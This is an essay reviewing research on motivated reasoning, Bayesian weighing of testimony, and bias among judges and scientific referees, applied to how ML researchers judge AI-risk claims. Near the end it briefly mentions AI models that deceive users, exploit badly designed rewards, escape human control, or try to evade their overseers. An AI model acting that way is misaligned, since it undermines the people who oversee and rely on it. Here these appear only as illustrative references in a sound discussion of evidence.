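One might hope that people who reason well are better at following evidence to an unwelcome conclusion. Kahan and colleagues tested this in the 2017 paper with 1,111 American adults. They measured each person's numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, on a nine-question test. Then they asked each person to interpret the results of one fictional study. In one version, medical researchers had tested a skin cream:

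| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't. Most people compare 223 with either 75 or 107, and both comparisons suggest that the cream works. The correct method is to compare proportions. The rash got worse in 25% of the people who used the cream and in 16% of those who didn't, so the cream seems to have done harm. For other participants, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the same numbers suggested the cream was effective.

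In the remaining versions, the same numbers described cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The columns gave the number of cities where crime fell and the number where it rose. The researchers again swapped the headings for some participants, so the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime in some versions and increased it in others.

59% of participants got the problem wrong. Among people in roughly the top tenth for numeracy, 75% answered correctly about the skin cream, but only 57% about the gun ban. Politics made no meaningful difference to answers about the cream. For the gun ban, highly numerate participants (seven correct answers on the numeracy test) were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. For less numerate participants (three correct answers), the difference was 25 points.

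Kahan and colleagues explain this by proposing that people do the calculation only when they dislike the answer they see at first glance. Suppose a table seems at first to show that the ban reduced crime. A numerate liberal likes this answer and stops there. A numerate conservative dislikes it, works out the proportions and finds that crime was more likely to rise in cities with the ban. A less numerate conservative dislikes it just as much but can't work out that it is wrong. Numeracy therefore helped conservatives by 21 percentage points when the right answer was welcome and by only 3 when it was unwelcome. For liberals, the figures were 32 and 11, and the 11-point difference could easily have been due to chance.

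If this is right, ML researchers would be hard to persuade, because they are among the most numerate people in the world. They would be unusually good at finding flaws in an unwelcome paper on AI risk, but no more likely than others to find them in a reassuring one.

But the experiment provided only weak evidence that numeracy makes people more partisan. The estimated increase in polarisation was 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of 16 points. The average participant answered 3.7 of the nine numeracy questions correctly, so relatively few people had the high scores that the result depends on.

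### Does reasoning skill make people more partisan?

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the numeracy result. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, gave similar problems to 76 Brown University students and included 55 in the main analysis. The students did better when the right answer suited their politics, but this bias was no stronger among more numerate students.

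Kahan objected to calling this a failed replication. In an email published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he pointed out that the sample was smaller than his and less varied in numeracy and politics. A 2017 guest post on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, also questioned whether the study was a convincing replication. The objection was fair, since only about 5% of the students leaned Republican, and Ballarini and Sloman acknowledged that their sample might have been too small to detect the effect.

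Later studies are harder to dismiss as too small. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues tested 746 people on immigration, far fewer than planned. Participants again favoured answers that suited their values, but the more numerate were not more polarised. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), which had greater statistical power and methods fixed in advance, did not reproduce the effect either.

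*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists both among four research projects that did not find such effects. It adds a 2023 study by Stagnaro and colleagues, who took account of criticisms of earlier replications and still found none.

Kahan's other evidence that skilled reasoners are more partisan comes largely from surveys, in which the Americans who know most about science are also the most divided over climate change and nuclear power. Such surveys can't show that skill causes the division, because people who know a lot about science may also know more about their party's positions and may have read more of its arguments.

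So there is fairly consistent evidence that people interpret data in favour of their own side, and little good evidence that numerate people do it more. The replications don't show that numeracy protects anyone, though. An ML researcher's mathematical ability therefore tells us little about how fairly she will judge an AI risk claim. (Whether training in a profession does more than general numeracy is a separate question.)

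Ballarini and Sloman also found a hint that showing students the competing interpretations of the data before they answered might reduce political bias. Without this help, the more numerate students did 25 percentage points better when the right answer suited their politics. With it, the difference was 3 points. For the less numerate, the difference fell from 26 points to 11, but they also got more answers wrong. The groups were small, but Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), in *Motivated Numeracy*, similarly found that political bias dropped when they simplified the problem. Some of the bias may therefore come from failing to notice a better interpretation rather than refusing to accept it. A paper on deceptive behaviour in AI models could set out the alarming and the reassuring interpretations side by side, with the evidence for each.

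### When the theory applies to a scientific field

Kahan and colleagues stress that the conditions for identity-protective cognition are rare. Hepatitis B, like HPV, is a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. Yet the Cultural Cognition Project notes that most US states added the hepatitis B vaccine to their childhood programmes without controversy, and that over 90% of children were getting it in the same years that legislatures fought over the HPV vaccine. Whether a subject that sounds divisive becomes so depends a good deal on how people first hear about it and who seems to be behind it.

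The theory can explain how scientists respond to a claim only if they belong to a recognisable group whose approval matters to them. Members of Kahan's groups share a moral outlook and support one another in many parts of life. A research field is usually a looser group, but its members decide who gets jobs, grants and good reviews. The group that matters may also be much smaller than the field. An ML researcher may not care what thousands of strangers at a conference think of her, but care a great deal what the ten people in her lab think.

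The belief must also mark membership of that group. Scientists agree on many things simply because the evidence is good, and a chemist's acceptance of the periodic table reveals little about her loyalties. Similarly, widespread doubt about AI catastrophe among ML researchers would not show that the doubt marks group membership. Stronger evidence would be that colleagues could guess a researcher's camp from his opinion on AI risk, and thought he had switched sides if he changed his mind.

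The theory also applies only if dissent harms researchers' standing, or they at least expect it to. If a researcher who starts to worry about AI risk can tell her colleagues and still attract students, funding and invitations, her standing isn't under threat. Her colleagues may still reject her argument, but identity-protective cognition wouldn't explain why.

Kahan also assumes that being wrong has little effect on the person who is wrong. This is true of the rancher's beliefs about the climate, but scientists' errors often do affect them. An ML researcher who misunderstands a training method may find out within days, when the model performs badly. If she misjudges the chance of a catastrophe twenty years from now, no experiment this week will reveal the mistake, and she will hear her colleagues' opinions long before she learns the answer. Her incentives on that question are more like the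 rancher's than in the rest of her work.

People who believe the danger is real can face the same conditions. A researcher at an organisation founded to prevent AI catastrophe could lose friends, and perhaps his job, by concluding that the risk is negligible. He would have a motive to search harder for flaws in reassuring results than in alarming ones.

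## Telling bias from reasonable distrust

An ML researcher who takes a warning more seriously from a colleague than from a philosopher may be protecting her standing in the field. She may also have good reason to think the colleague is more likely to be right. To tell the difference, we need to know how much weight someone who only wants the truth should give a speaker's word. We can work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence.

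### A warning as evidence

A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it had there been no danger. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability that the speaker would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the probability that he would give it if it were not. Bayes' rule then says:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

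Suppose an ML researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then hears a warning from someone who would have a 90% chance of giving it if the danger were real and a 30% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her odds become 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%.

The table compares this speaker with two others, again using hypothetical figures. The last column shows what the researcher should believe if the speaker has the chance to warn her and doesn't.

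| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| Would warn almost regardless | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6% | 2.6% |
| Pays a price for warning | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 34% | 2.7% |

The speaker who would harm her own interests by warning stays silent half the time even when the danger is real. But she almost never raises a false alarm, so her warning changes the researcher's belief the most. This is why testimony against one's own interest can be so persuasive.

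A warning from a campaigner who would give it almost regardless of the danger barely changes the researcher's estimate, and one from a speaker who doesn't know the subject may not change it at all. If a philosopher can't tell dangerous systems from safe ones and would warn half the time in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the researcher's estimate should stay at 5%. She can therefore ignore an outsider's warning without being prejudiced against outsiders.

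But the researcher's ratio has to reflect what this particular speaker knows and why he speaks, and "outsider" is only a rough guide to that. A philosopher who has spent fifteen years on the technical literature may deserve a ratio of 3. If she gives him the same 1.1 as a campaigner because neither has trained a model, she is making a mistake, though perhaps an honest one.

### When insiders deserve less weight

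Likelihood ratios multiply when speakers reach their conclusions independently. Two fairly reliable speakers who both warn of danger should raise the researcher's belief from 5% to 32%. But if one of them is only repeating the other, her belief should rise only to 14%.

The opinions of people in the same field often aren't independent. They may all benefit from the field's growth, or their training may lead them all to overlook the same kind of failure. Suppose that ML researchers would call AI safe with probability 0.9 if it were safe and 0.8 if it were not. Reassurance from one of them should lower the researcher's belief that AI is unsafe only from 5% to about 4.5%. If she hears the same from ten colleagues and treats their opinions as independent, her belief will fall to 1.6%. If all ten rely on the same untested assumption, she should stay near 4.5%, because the other nine have told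 her almost nothing new.

An outsider who knows the subject and doesn't share the assumption could be more informative than all ten. If he would call AI safe with probability 0.9 when it is safe and 0.3 when it isn't, his reassurance alone should lower her belief to 1.7%.

The same person can deserve little weight when he says what suits his field and a lot when he says the opposite. This applies equally to organisations founded to prevent AI catastrophe, whose members may share both a stake in the danger and assumptions about it. Peers often know things that outsiders don't, so they aren't worse sources in general. But a listener who gives them extra weight on every question is no more rational than one who never does.

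### What makes reasoning motivated

The researcher can use Bayes' rule to update a belief with a likelihood ratio, but needs some other way to get the ratio. Kahan (2016) uses this gap in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* to define motivated reasoning and distinguish it from confirmation bias. The table applies his distinctions to an ML researcher who hears a warning about AI.

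| Way of reasoning | What determines the likelihood ratio | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-seeking | Standards that don't depend on the conclusion | She asks how the speaker tested the claim |
| Confirmation bias | Her existing belief | She already thinks AI is safe, so she decides the speaker is no expert |
| Politically motivated reasoning | Whether accepting the evidence would bring her beliefs closer to her group's | Her lab thinks AI is safe, so she decides the speaker is no expert |

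In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan describes the defining feature of politically motivated reasoning as opportunistically adjusting the weight given to evidence. A person who does this may still multiply her prior odds by that weight (the likelihood ratio) correctly, but she arrived at the weight in the wrong way.

Confirmation bias is easy to mistake for motivated reasoning because people's groups also influence what they already believe. A researcher whose lab dismisses AI risk will probably be sceptical herself, so her rejection of a warning will match both her own opinion and the lab's. Kahan suggests two ways to tell the two biases apart. One is to change what the evidence means for the group without changing people's existing beliefs, as he and his colleagues did by linking climate change to geoengineering. The other is to choose a subject people have no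 opinion about. In experiments on nanotechnology, people with different political commitments disagreed more if they had read about the subject than if they had read nothing. Confirmation bias gives no reason to expect this, because the readers had no earlier belief to confirm.

### The same data without a motive

Two groups that read the same evidence and move further apart are not necessarily biased, as Kahan shows with an invented example. Three Democrats and three Republicans read a study, and all six agree that its findings are three times as likely if humans are the main cause of climate change as if they are not (a likelihood ratio of 3). Beforehand, two of the Democrats and one of the Republicans think that humans are probably the main cause. Afterwards, all three Democrats think so, but still only one Republican does. The gap between the parties' average estimates grows from 38 percentage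 points to 55.

This happens for two reasons that don't involve bias. First, people start from different beliefs. The study takes one Democrat from 33% to 60%, past the halfway point, but takes one Republican only from 1% to 3%. Second, the other two Republicans had read the study and taken it into account before the experiment, so they have no reason to change their minds again. Many ML researchers have likewise heard the main arguments about AI risk, so those who don't react when an experimenter shows them one may have taken it into account years ago.

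Differences in trust can have the same effect. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change also fits people who want the truth but disagree about which sources are credible. A survey would record the same answer from someone who rejects a scientific report because she dislikes its conclusion and someone who has never trusted scientists much and would have rejected the report whatever it concluded.

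When a message backfires, its audience isn't necessarily biased. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which Republicans read one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change. None of the messages increased support, and three reduced it. Such a response can be reasonable, because if you believe that a speaker is well informed and wants the opposite of what you want, his recommendation is a good reason to do the reverse.

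Whether someone is biased or reasonably distrustful affects what might persuade them. An ML researcher who distrusts philosophical arguments because experiments have served her better might change her mind after a good experiment. If she distrusts them because she is protecting her place in the field, she will look for a flaw in the experiment too.

Randomised experiments don't automatically solve the problem. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two most common designs:

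- In outcome switching, researchers describe identical methods as having led to a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. Kahan's fictional scientists and his gun-ban tables fit this description.
- In party cues, researchers attribute identical information to a welcome or an unwelcome source, as Cohen did with welfare policies.

Researchers testing for bias want to change only how much people would like the information to be true. But changing the conclusion also changes how well it fits with what people already know, and changing the source also changes their grounds for trust. Random assignment lets researchers tell that the change had an effect, but not which of these differences caused it.

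A hypothetical example illustrates this objection. Two readers see a warning from a scientist they have never heard of, and both think there is an even chance that he is reliable. A reliable scientist would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not, while an alarmist would warn with probability 0.9 in either case. One reader puts the probability of danger at 5% and the other at 50%. By Bayes' rule, after the warning the sceptical reader should think there is a 13% chance that the scientist is reliable, and the other reader 36%. This resembles what Kahan and colleagues found when people rated fictional scientists, but here the ratings differ only because the readers began with different estimates of the danger, and neither reader is motivated by loyalty to a group.

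Both readers should still give the warning the same likelihood ratio, 1.8. This raises the sceptic's estimate of the danger from 5% to about 9%, and the other reader's from 50% to 64%. So people can give a scientist's words the same weight and still rate his expertise very differently after hearing his conclusion. Ratings of expertise are therefore a poor measure of that weight, which is what Kahan's definition is about.

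### A different author can make it a different claim

Explaining a disagreement by bias or distrust assumes that everyone is judging the same claim. The social psychologist Solomon Asch questioned this in 1948. In earlier experiments, Americans had agreed more with a sentence praising "a little rebellion" when they thought Thomas Jefferson, its actual author, had written it than when they thought Lenin had. Psychologists took this to mean that people judge statements by the author's prestige. Asch asked students what they thought the sentence meant. They disagreed with it more under Lenin's name because they tended to take "rebellion" to mean violent revolution, whereas under Jefferson's name they tended to take it to mean peaceful political agitation.

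Readers can easily interpret a short statement about AI differently depending on whose name is on it. The *Statement on AI Risk* doesn't say how AI might cause extinction or what anyone should do about it. An ML researcher might think of autonomous weapons when she reads it under the retired admiral's name, and of systems that escape human control when she reads it under Hinton's. If she agrees only with Hinton, she may simply find the second danger more plausible.

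Druckman and McGrath include a similar explanation among three possible reasons why partisans support a climate policy more when their own party sponsors it. Partisans may infer that the policy has different contents, they may be protecting their identity as party members, or they may not have changed their opinion and be using the survey to show support for their party.

If people use a name to fill in missing details, supplying the details should make the name matter less. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments on party endorsements that fit this prediction. Information about the policy weakened the influence of the endorsements, but effortful thinking by itself did not. An author who wants ML researchers to judge her argument and not her affiliation might therefore do better to state her claims in detail than to ask them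 to think hard.

Asch's explanation doesn't rule out bias, because people can choose an interpretation that suits them. A researcher who wants to dismiss a critic may settle on the silliest thing the critic could have meant. To find out whether this happens, an experimenter would have to ask readers to restate the claim in their own words and then see whether the name attached to it still matters among those who understood it the same way.

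### Designs that could separate the explanations

Kahan addresses the problem by showing everyone the same evidence and randomly varying what it means for their group. In one experiment, people watched a film of a protest and judged whether the demonstrators had blocked and screamed at passers-by. Some thought the demonstrators were opponents of abortion, and others thought they were gay-rights advocates. People with opposing values saw different things in the same film, and the pattern reversed when the cause changed. They had never seen this protest before, so they couldn't have already had an opinion on what happened at it. But they could have had expectations about how each kind of protester behaves, so the objection to party cues still partly applies.

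*Of preferences and priors* reports four experiments with 4,010 participants, some of whom rated the quality of a politically relevant study without knowing what it had found. Their ratings served as an impartial benchmark for the ratings of people who did know. Participants' preferences and prior beliefs each independently biased their judgments. This is among the better evidence that people's judgment of a study is affected by the conclusion they want, as well as the one they expect. However, the researchers didn't assign preferences at random, and if they measured prior beliefs imperfectly, some of the effect of those beliefs could look like an effect of preferences.

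In Lilley and Wheaton's *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?* (2024), some participants learned a fact relevant to a political opinion and then gave their opinion. Others read the same fact as a hypothetical and said what they would think if it were true. People moved less in response to the real fact than the hypothetical one, especially when the fact was unfavourable to their side. A hypothetical conclusion doesn't commit them to anything, so they have less reason to resist it. Distrust could also contribute to the gap, since people may doubt a fact they are told is real but have no need to doubt one they are only asked to suppose.

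The cleanest tests use artificial information whose value the experimenter knows. Little and Nunnari (2025) describe one by Michael Thaler in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* Participants guess a number that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message that the answer is above or below their guess, from a source that may or may not be truthful. Because they considered both equally likely, the message gives them no evidence about whether the source is truthful. Participants still trusted the source more when it said what they wanted to hear. Neither prior beliefs nor differences in trust can easily explain that, but few arguments about AI have such a simple structure.

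Little and Nunnari wanted a test that works with ordinary political arguments, so they proposed varying whether people learn the author's name before or after reading the argument. Under Bayes' rule, a reader multiplies her odds by one ratio for the name and another for the argument, and the result is the same in either order. But if the name makes her want to accept or reject the argument, the name should matter more when she sees it first.

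They tried this with 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans and six real ballot proposals, such as one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Participants saw which party's politicians supported the proposal, either before or after reading a reason for or against it. Support was about 12 percentage points higher when their own party endorsed the proposal than when the other party did, and 5.5 points higher when the reason was favourable than when it was unfavourable. The endorsement had no more influence when it came before the reason than when it came after. The estimated change was slightly negative, and the data ruled out an increase of more than about one point.

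The result suggests that people were using their party's opinion as information, though many researchers would have taken the 12-point effect alone as proof of bias. But Little and Nunnari had to choose proposals with supporters and opponents in both parties to vary the endorsements honestly. Loyalty might interfere more on an issue where everybody already knows their group's position.

In a second experiment, also with about 1,500 people, Little and Nunnari left the parties out. They randomly assigned participants to write an argument for or against a proposal, with a bonus for being persuasive. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal ended up 7 points more favourable to it than those arguing against. The gap was almost 12 points among participants who knew their side from the start. These participants seem to have read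 the information as advocates, although they weren't significantly better at remembering the parts that supported their side.

If this applies to scientists, the situation in which an ML researcher reads about AI risk could affect her judgment more than her loyalty to the field does. She might judge a paper fairly when she reads it out of curiosity and unfairly when she is preparing to rebut it on a panel. Professional advocates on either side would be reading to rebut most of the time.

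An experimenter could easily adapt the order test by showing ML researchers an essay on AI risk with the author's name at either the top or the end, and varying whether the author is a peer. If the name had the same effect in both positions, that would suggest that readers treat it as evidence. A larger effect at the top would suggest that the name changes how they read, though loyalty may not be the reason. A busy researcher may skim an unknown author's essay because she expects to learn little from it.

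Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that only an experiment that changes people's motives can tell bias from reasonable distrust, and that nobody has yet done this cleanly. Druckman and McGrath describe an attempt in which some people expected to justify their position on an energy law, and others their party affiliation. Party endorsements had no effect on those who expected to justify their position. But people who expect to justify their party affiliation may say things they don't believe, so the experiment can't fully separate biased belief from a show of party loyalty.

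Paying people for correct answers is another way to change their motive. As Kahan recounts, Khanna and Sood did this with a problem like his gun-ban table, and highly numerate participants gave fewer politically convenient answers. Some researchers conclude from such results that partisans don't really believe what they tell pollsters. Kahan replies that the unpaid answers are more realistic, because nobody pays citizens for accurate beliefs in ordinary life.

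The evidence so far doesn't show that people always reason like partisans, or that they never do. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) argues that earlier research doesn't justify calling partisan bias pervasive or inevitable. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's final political beliefs with the beliefs they would have reached by applying Bayes' rule without bias. More analytic thinkers came closer to those unbiased beliefs, and there was little sign that their skill made them more partisan.

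One kind of motivated reasoning would be almost impossible to detect. Little and Nunnari point out that if a motive has affected only a person's starting belief, she will respond to new evidence exactly like someone who reached the same belief honestly. An ML researcher might have settled on 5% because the people she admired in graduate school laughed at anything higher. If she has weighed every argument fairly since then, no experiment on how she responds to evidence will reveal where the 5% came from. This kind of bias would also do less lasting harm, because with enough good evidence she would eventually agree with people who started with different beliefs.

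## Whether professional training protects against bias

Most participants in the experiments on motivated reasoning were students or members of the public. ML researchers also have professional judgment, the habits of perception and reasoning that people acquire through training and practice in a specialised field. If those habits keep group loyalty from affecting how researchers assess evidence, much of what these experiments found won't apply to them. The most direct test comes from law, where setting aside one's politics is a large part of the job.

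### Water in the desert

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave two legal problems to 253 US state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public, and asked everyone to imagine being the judge.

In one problem, the law forbade leaving junk or other debris in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a stretch of desert on the Mexican border. Half the participants learned that the defendants were aid workers who had put the water there for people entering the country illegally. The other half learned that they were construction workers building a border fence who planned to drink the water themselves. This difference doesn't affect whether the containers are debris, but it affects who would welcome a conviction.

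In the other problem, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre that either provided information about abortion or counselled women against it. He had warned the centre that a job applicant belonged to the opposing side. He didn't know that the leak was illegal, and the law applied only to officials who "knowingly" violated it.

Members of the public tended to follow their cultural values. In the water case, 77% of hierarchical individualists ruled against the aid workers but only 41% against the construction workers. Among egalitarian communitarians, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers. The table shows how much more likely, on average across the two problems, each group was to find a violation when that verdict suited their values than when it didn't.

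| Group | Bias (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

Most judges and lawyers decided that the containers weren't debris and that the officer had broken the law, whichever version they read. Their cultural values didn't explain the disagreements among them. The students fell in between, and the experiment was too small to establish whether they were biased.

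The study was also too small to rule out a slight bias among the professionals. The judges' answers were 20 times as likely under no bias as under a 10-point bias, but only 2.7 times as likely as under a 5-point bias. For the lawyers, the data couldn't distinguish no bias from a 5-point bias.

The same participants also rated how serious various risks to society were. Like the public, the judges divided along cultural lines over global warming and the legalisation of marijuana, and neither legal training nor experience on the bench gave any meaningful protection against this. So the judges did have strong cultural values, and whatever kept those values out of their legal rulings did not work on other subjects.

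Perhaps judges rule neutrally because they see neutrality as their role. Pryor (2016), in *The Psychology of Legal Decision Making*, found that people relied less on their own preferences when he asked them to think "like a judge", and that even a little legal training made them much more responsive to this request. But everyone in Kahan's experiment had to imagine being a judge, and the public still followed their values, so the role can't be the whole explanation. Pryor also found that an irrelevant, unpleasant image still influenced people just as much when they were thinking like a judge, and that laughter during oral argument seemed to affect the votes of Supreme Court justices.

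### Learning what to notice

Kahan and colleagues explain their result with an idea from Howard Margolis, who studied why experts and the public disagree about risk. Margolis thought that expertise depends heavily on recognising patterns. Strong chess players, for instance, win by seeing that a position resembles others that have worked out well, rather than by thinking more moves ahead. A doctor has to notice which diseases a patient's symptoms resemble before she knows which tests to order. A lawyer who reads the water case presumably sees a question about the word "debris", where somebody without legal training sees a story about immigration.

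Experts acquire these patterns by reviewing their successes and failures over years of practice, so Kahan and colleagues did not expect the protection to extend beyond a person's own field. A judge may have seen hundreds of disputes over the wording of a law, but they give her no patterns for judging a climate forecast.

The judges' agreement doesn't prove that they were right, since they could all have learned the same mistake. The researchers could check whether verdicts followed cultural values, but both laws were ambiguous, so there was no independent answer to compare the verdicts with.

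### Two conjectures about scientists

Studies of the general public led Kahan to think that skilled reasoners are more partisan. In a 2015 note for the Cultural Cognition Project, *Scientists & identity-protective cognition?*, he considered what this means for scientists. The studies had included too few scientists to support any conclusion about them.

The first of his two conjectures is that training protects scientists, as it does the judges, when they assess evidence in their own field, but that outside it they are as partisan as anyone. On this view, a climate scientist would judge temperature records fairly but might misread a study of gun control.

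The second is that a belief can become so tied to a field's identity that accepting it counts as a sign of basic competence. Scientists in the field would then agree on it whether or not it was true, because doubting it would lose them recognition and status.

The difference between the two conjectures matters a great deal for ML researchers. The loyalties that could have distorted the judges' rulings came from outside the law. A judge could rule for or against the aid workers without her colleagues doubting that she understood statutes. An ML researcher who concludes that her field could cause a catastrophe might face pressure from the profession itself. Her training may keep her politics from biasing her judgment, but it also taught her what competent ML researchers believe.

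### Referees and an impossible number

An experiment on journal referees in *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) supports the second conjecture. Mahoney chose 75 guest reviewers of a journal that promoted behaviour modification, a branch of psychology that relies on rewarding people for what they do. Critics had argued that rewards can destroy a child's natural interest in an activity, but almost all behaviourists denied this.

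Mahoney sent the referees a manuscript about an invented experiment on this question. In it, researchers gave preschool children toys for solving puzzles, then stopped the rewards and watched whether the children stayed interested. All the referees read the same introduction and methods. In one version the results supported the use of rewards. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on two of the curves in the graph, along with the matching data, so that rewards seemed to have done harm. A third version contained no results. (Two more groups read versions with mixed results and mostly recommended rejection.)

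The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| What referees rated | Welcome results | Unwelcome results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Whether to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Referees who saw welcome results typically recommended publication after moderate changes, while those who saw unwelcome results recommended major changes or rejection, although the experimental procedure was the same. The referees were specialists judging research in their own field, so by the first conjecture their training should have protected them from bias.

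The manuscript also contained a mistake that Mahoney hadn't planned. It stated that researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 25% of the referees who read welcome results noticed a problem with the numbers, compared with 71% of those who read unwelcome results.

The difference in ratings isn't necessarily irrational, since it can be reasonable to doubt a surprising result. MacCoun (1998) argues in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* that some biased interpretations of evidence are defensible. But the numbers were just as wrong in the version that referees liked. Even if it makes sense for each referee to look harder for mistakes in surprising papers, when every referee does so, mistakes will get through in papers that confirm what researchers in the field already believe.

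Unlike the judges, these specialists did not converge. They expected the agreement between their ratings of the methods to be 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, but it was 0.03. Perhaps psychologists have fewer shared patterns to guide them than lawyers do.

Mahoney's groups were small, with 12 referees for the welcome results and 14 for the unwelcome ones, and the difference in the methods ratings was barely significant. He also inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they had reviewed for instead of asking them. Emerson and colleagues later tested 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, in a trial that the European Association of Science Editors summarises in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). The reviewers preferred a version of a paper that reported a positive finding to one that reported no difference. They also rated the positive version's methods higher and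 found fewer errors in it.

That trial tested a preference for positive findings, which reviewers can have whatever they believe about the treatment. That preference can't easily explain Mahoney's result, because both of his main versions reported a clear effect. Still, his figures may be too high. Discover describes a later preregistered experiment with dummy submissions and notes that the few earlier studies of this kind generally found larger effects.

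### Believers and sceptics

Jonathan Koehler (1993) studied people with even more invested in the answer. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, whom he found through parapsychological and sceptical organisations. About 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied, and each evaluated an invented experiment on telepathy. Koehler varied whether the result supported telepathy and how well the experiment was designed, for example whether it used blind judges.

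Both groups rated the experiment more favourably when its result agreed with their beliefs. In his 2015 note, Kahan describes the effect as substantially larger among the sceptics, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). With only 39 sceptics, this is weak evidence that sceptics are more biased.

Koehler also found that prior beliefs influenced general verdicts about a study more than answers to specific, analytical questions about it. An editor who wants a fair review of a paper on AI risk might therefore learn more by asking reviewers whether the controls were adequate than whether the paper is any good.

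Kahan acknowledges that researchers usually read this experiment as a demonstration of confirmation bias. He thinks it may also show identity-protective cognition, because these scientists had devoted much of their time to promoting their side's view, and that view defined their group. But Koehler's other experiment gives a reason to doubt this. According to MacCoun, Koehler instilled weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues in participants, then showed them studies that agreed or disagreed with those beliefs. Participants preferred the studies that agreed, especially if the belief was strong. Nobody belongs to a group formed around a fictitious issue, so a prior belief can produce the effect without group loyalty.

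The scientists in these experiments behaved much like laypeople. MacCoun describes a 1979 experiment in which 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it read about two invented studies of whether it deters murder. When a comparison between states found that the death penalty deterred murder, one supporter praised the researchers' careful selection of states. When the same design produced the opposite result, another supporter complained of flaws in the selection.

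Other evidence is more favourable to scientists. In one experiment, psychologists estimated the size of effects from published research, read the results of attempts to replicate them and revised their estimates. They moved in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule required, both when the replication should have made them more confident in the original finding and when it should have made them less confident. General caution seems a better explanation for this than a desire mainly to defend their field's findings, which should have made them underreact more to results that weakened them.

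### Whether scientists' judgments of risk follow their politics

Kahan cites two 2015 surveys, one by Bolsen, Druckman and Cook and the other by Carlton and colleagues. In both, scientists' positions on contested risks such as climate change were related to their political or cultural outlook, but much less strongly than the public's were.

This doesn't fit neatly with the judges experiment, because most of the surveys asked scientists about risks outside their own specialty, where Kahan's first conjecture doesn't predict that their training would protect them. Perhaps scientists are more willing than judges to trust experts in other sciences. The surveys also provide little evidence about how scientists judge risks within their own field. Kahan names only one exception, a 1995 Canadian study of how experts and laypeople judge the risks of chemicals.

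A scientist's employer can also be a poor guide to her beliefs. MacCoun was surprised to learn of surveys in which most scientists with tobacco industry funding acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. He adds that acknowledging this doesn't excuse their professional conduct. Outsiders who assume that researchers at AI companies privately dismiss the danger could likewise be wrong.

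### Is AI risk part of machine learning?

If training protects people only within their own field, it matters whether an AI risk claim falls within the expertise of ML researchers.

There is a good case that professional training protects against bias. Many arguments about AI risk depend on how machines learn, such as whether a training method could produce a model that deceives its users, or whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. ML researchers work on closely related problems and often find out quickly when they are wrong. Someone who has watched dozens of models exploit badly designed rewards has the kind of experience that Margolis thought expert judgment depends on. She may notice at once that a philosopher has assumed something no training method does, or that a reassuring colleague has overlooked a common failure.

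Training in machine learning may not protect researchers from bias about AI catastrophe, because catastrophe involves much more than machine learning. Someone estimating its probability has to consider systems nobody has built, how companies and governments would respond to early warnings, and whether people could regain control after losing it. Working with today's models gives a researcher no record of past successes and failures on such questions. Field's survey suggests she may not even know the main concepts. She would then be like a judge assessing climate change, who is intelligent and used to weighing evidence but no less partisan than other people.

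Some evidence could divide ML researchers even when they all understand the technology. MacCoun describes several studies by Plous, who told psychology students, military cadets and professional antinuclear activists about a nuclear breakdown that had not led to catastrophe. Afterwards, people who already opposed the technology felt less safe and people who supported it felt safer. If overseers catch an AI system trying to evade them, one researcher can conclude that such systems are dangerous and another that the safeguards work. Knowing how engineers trained the system may not settle which researcher is right.

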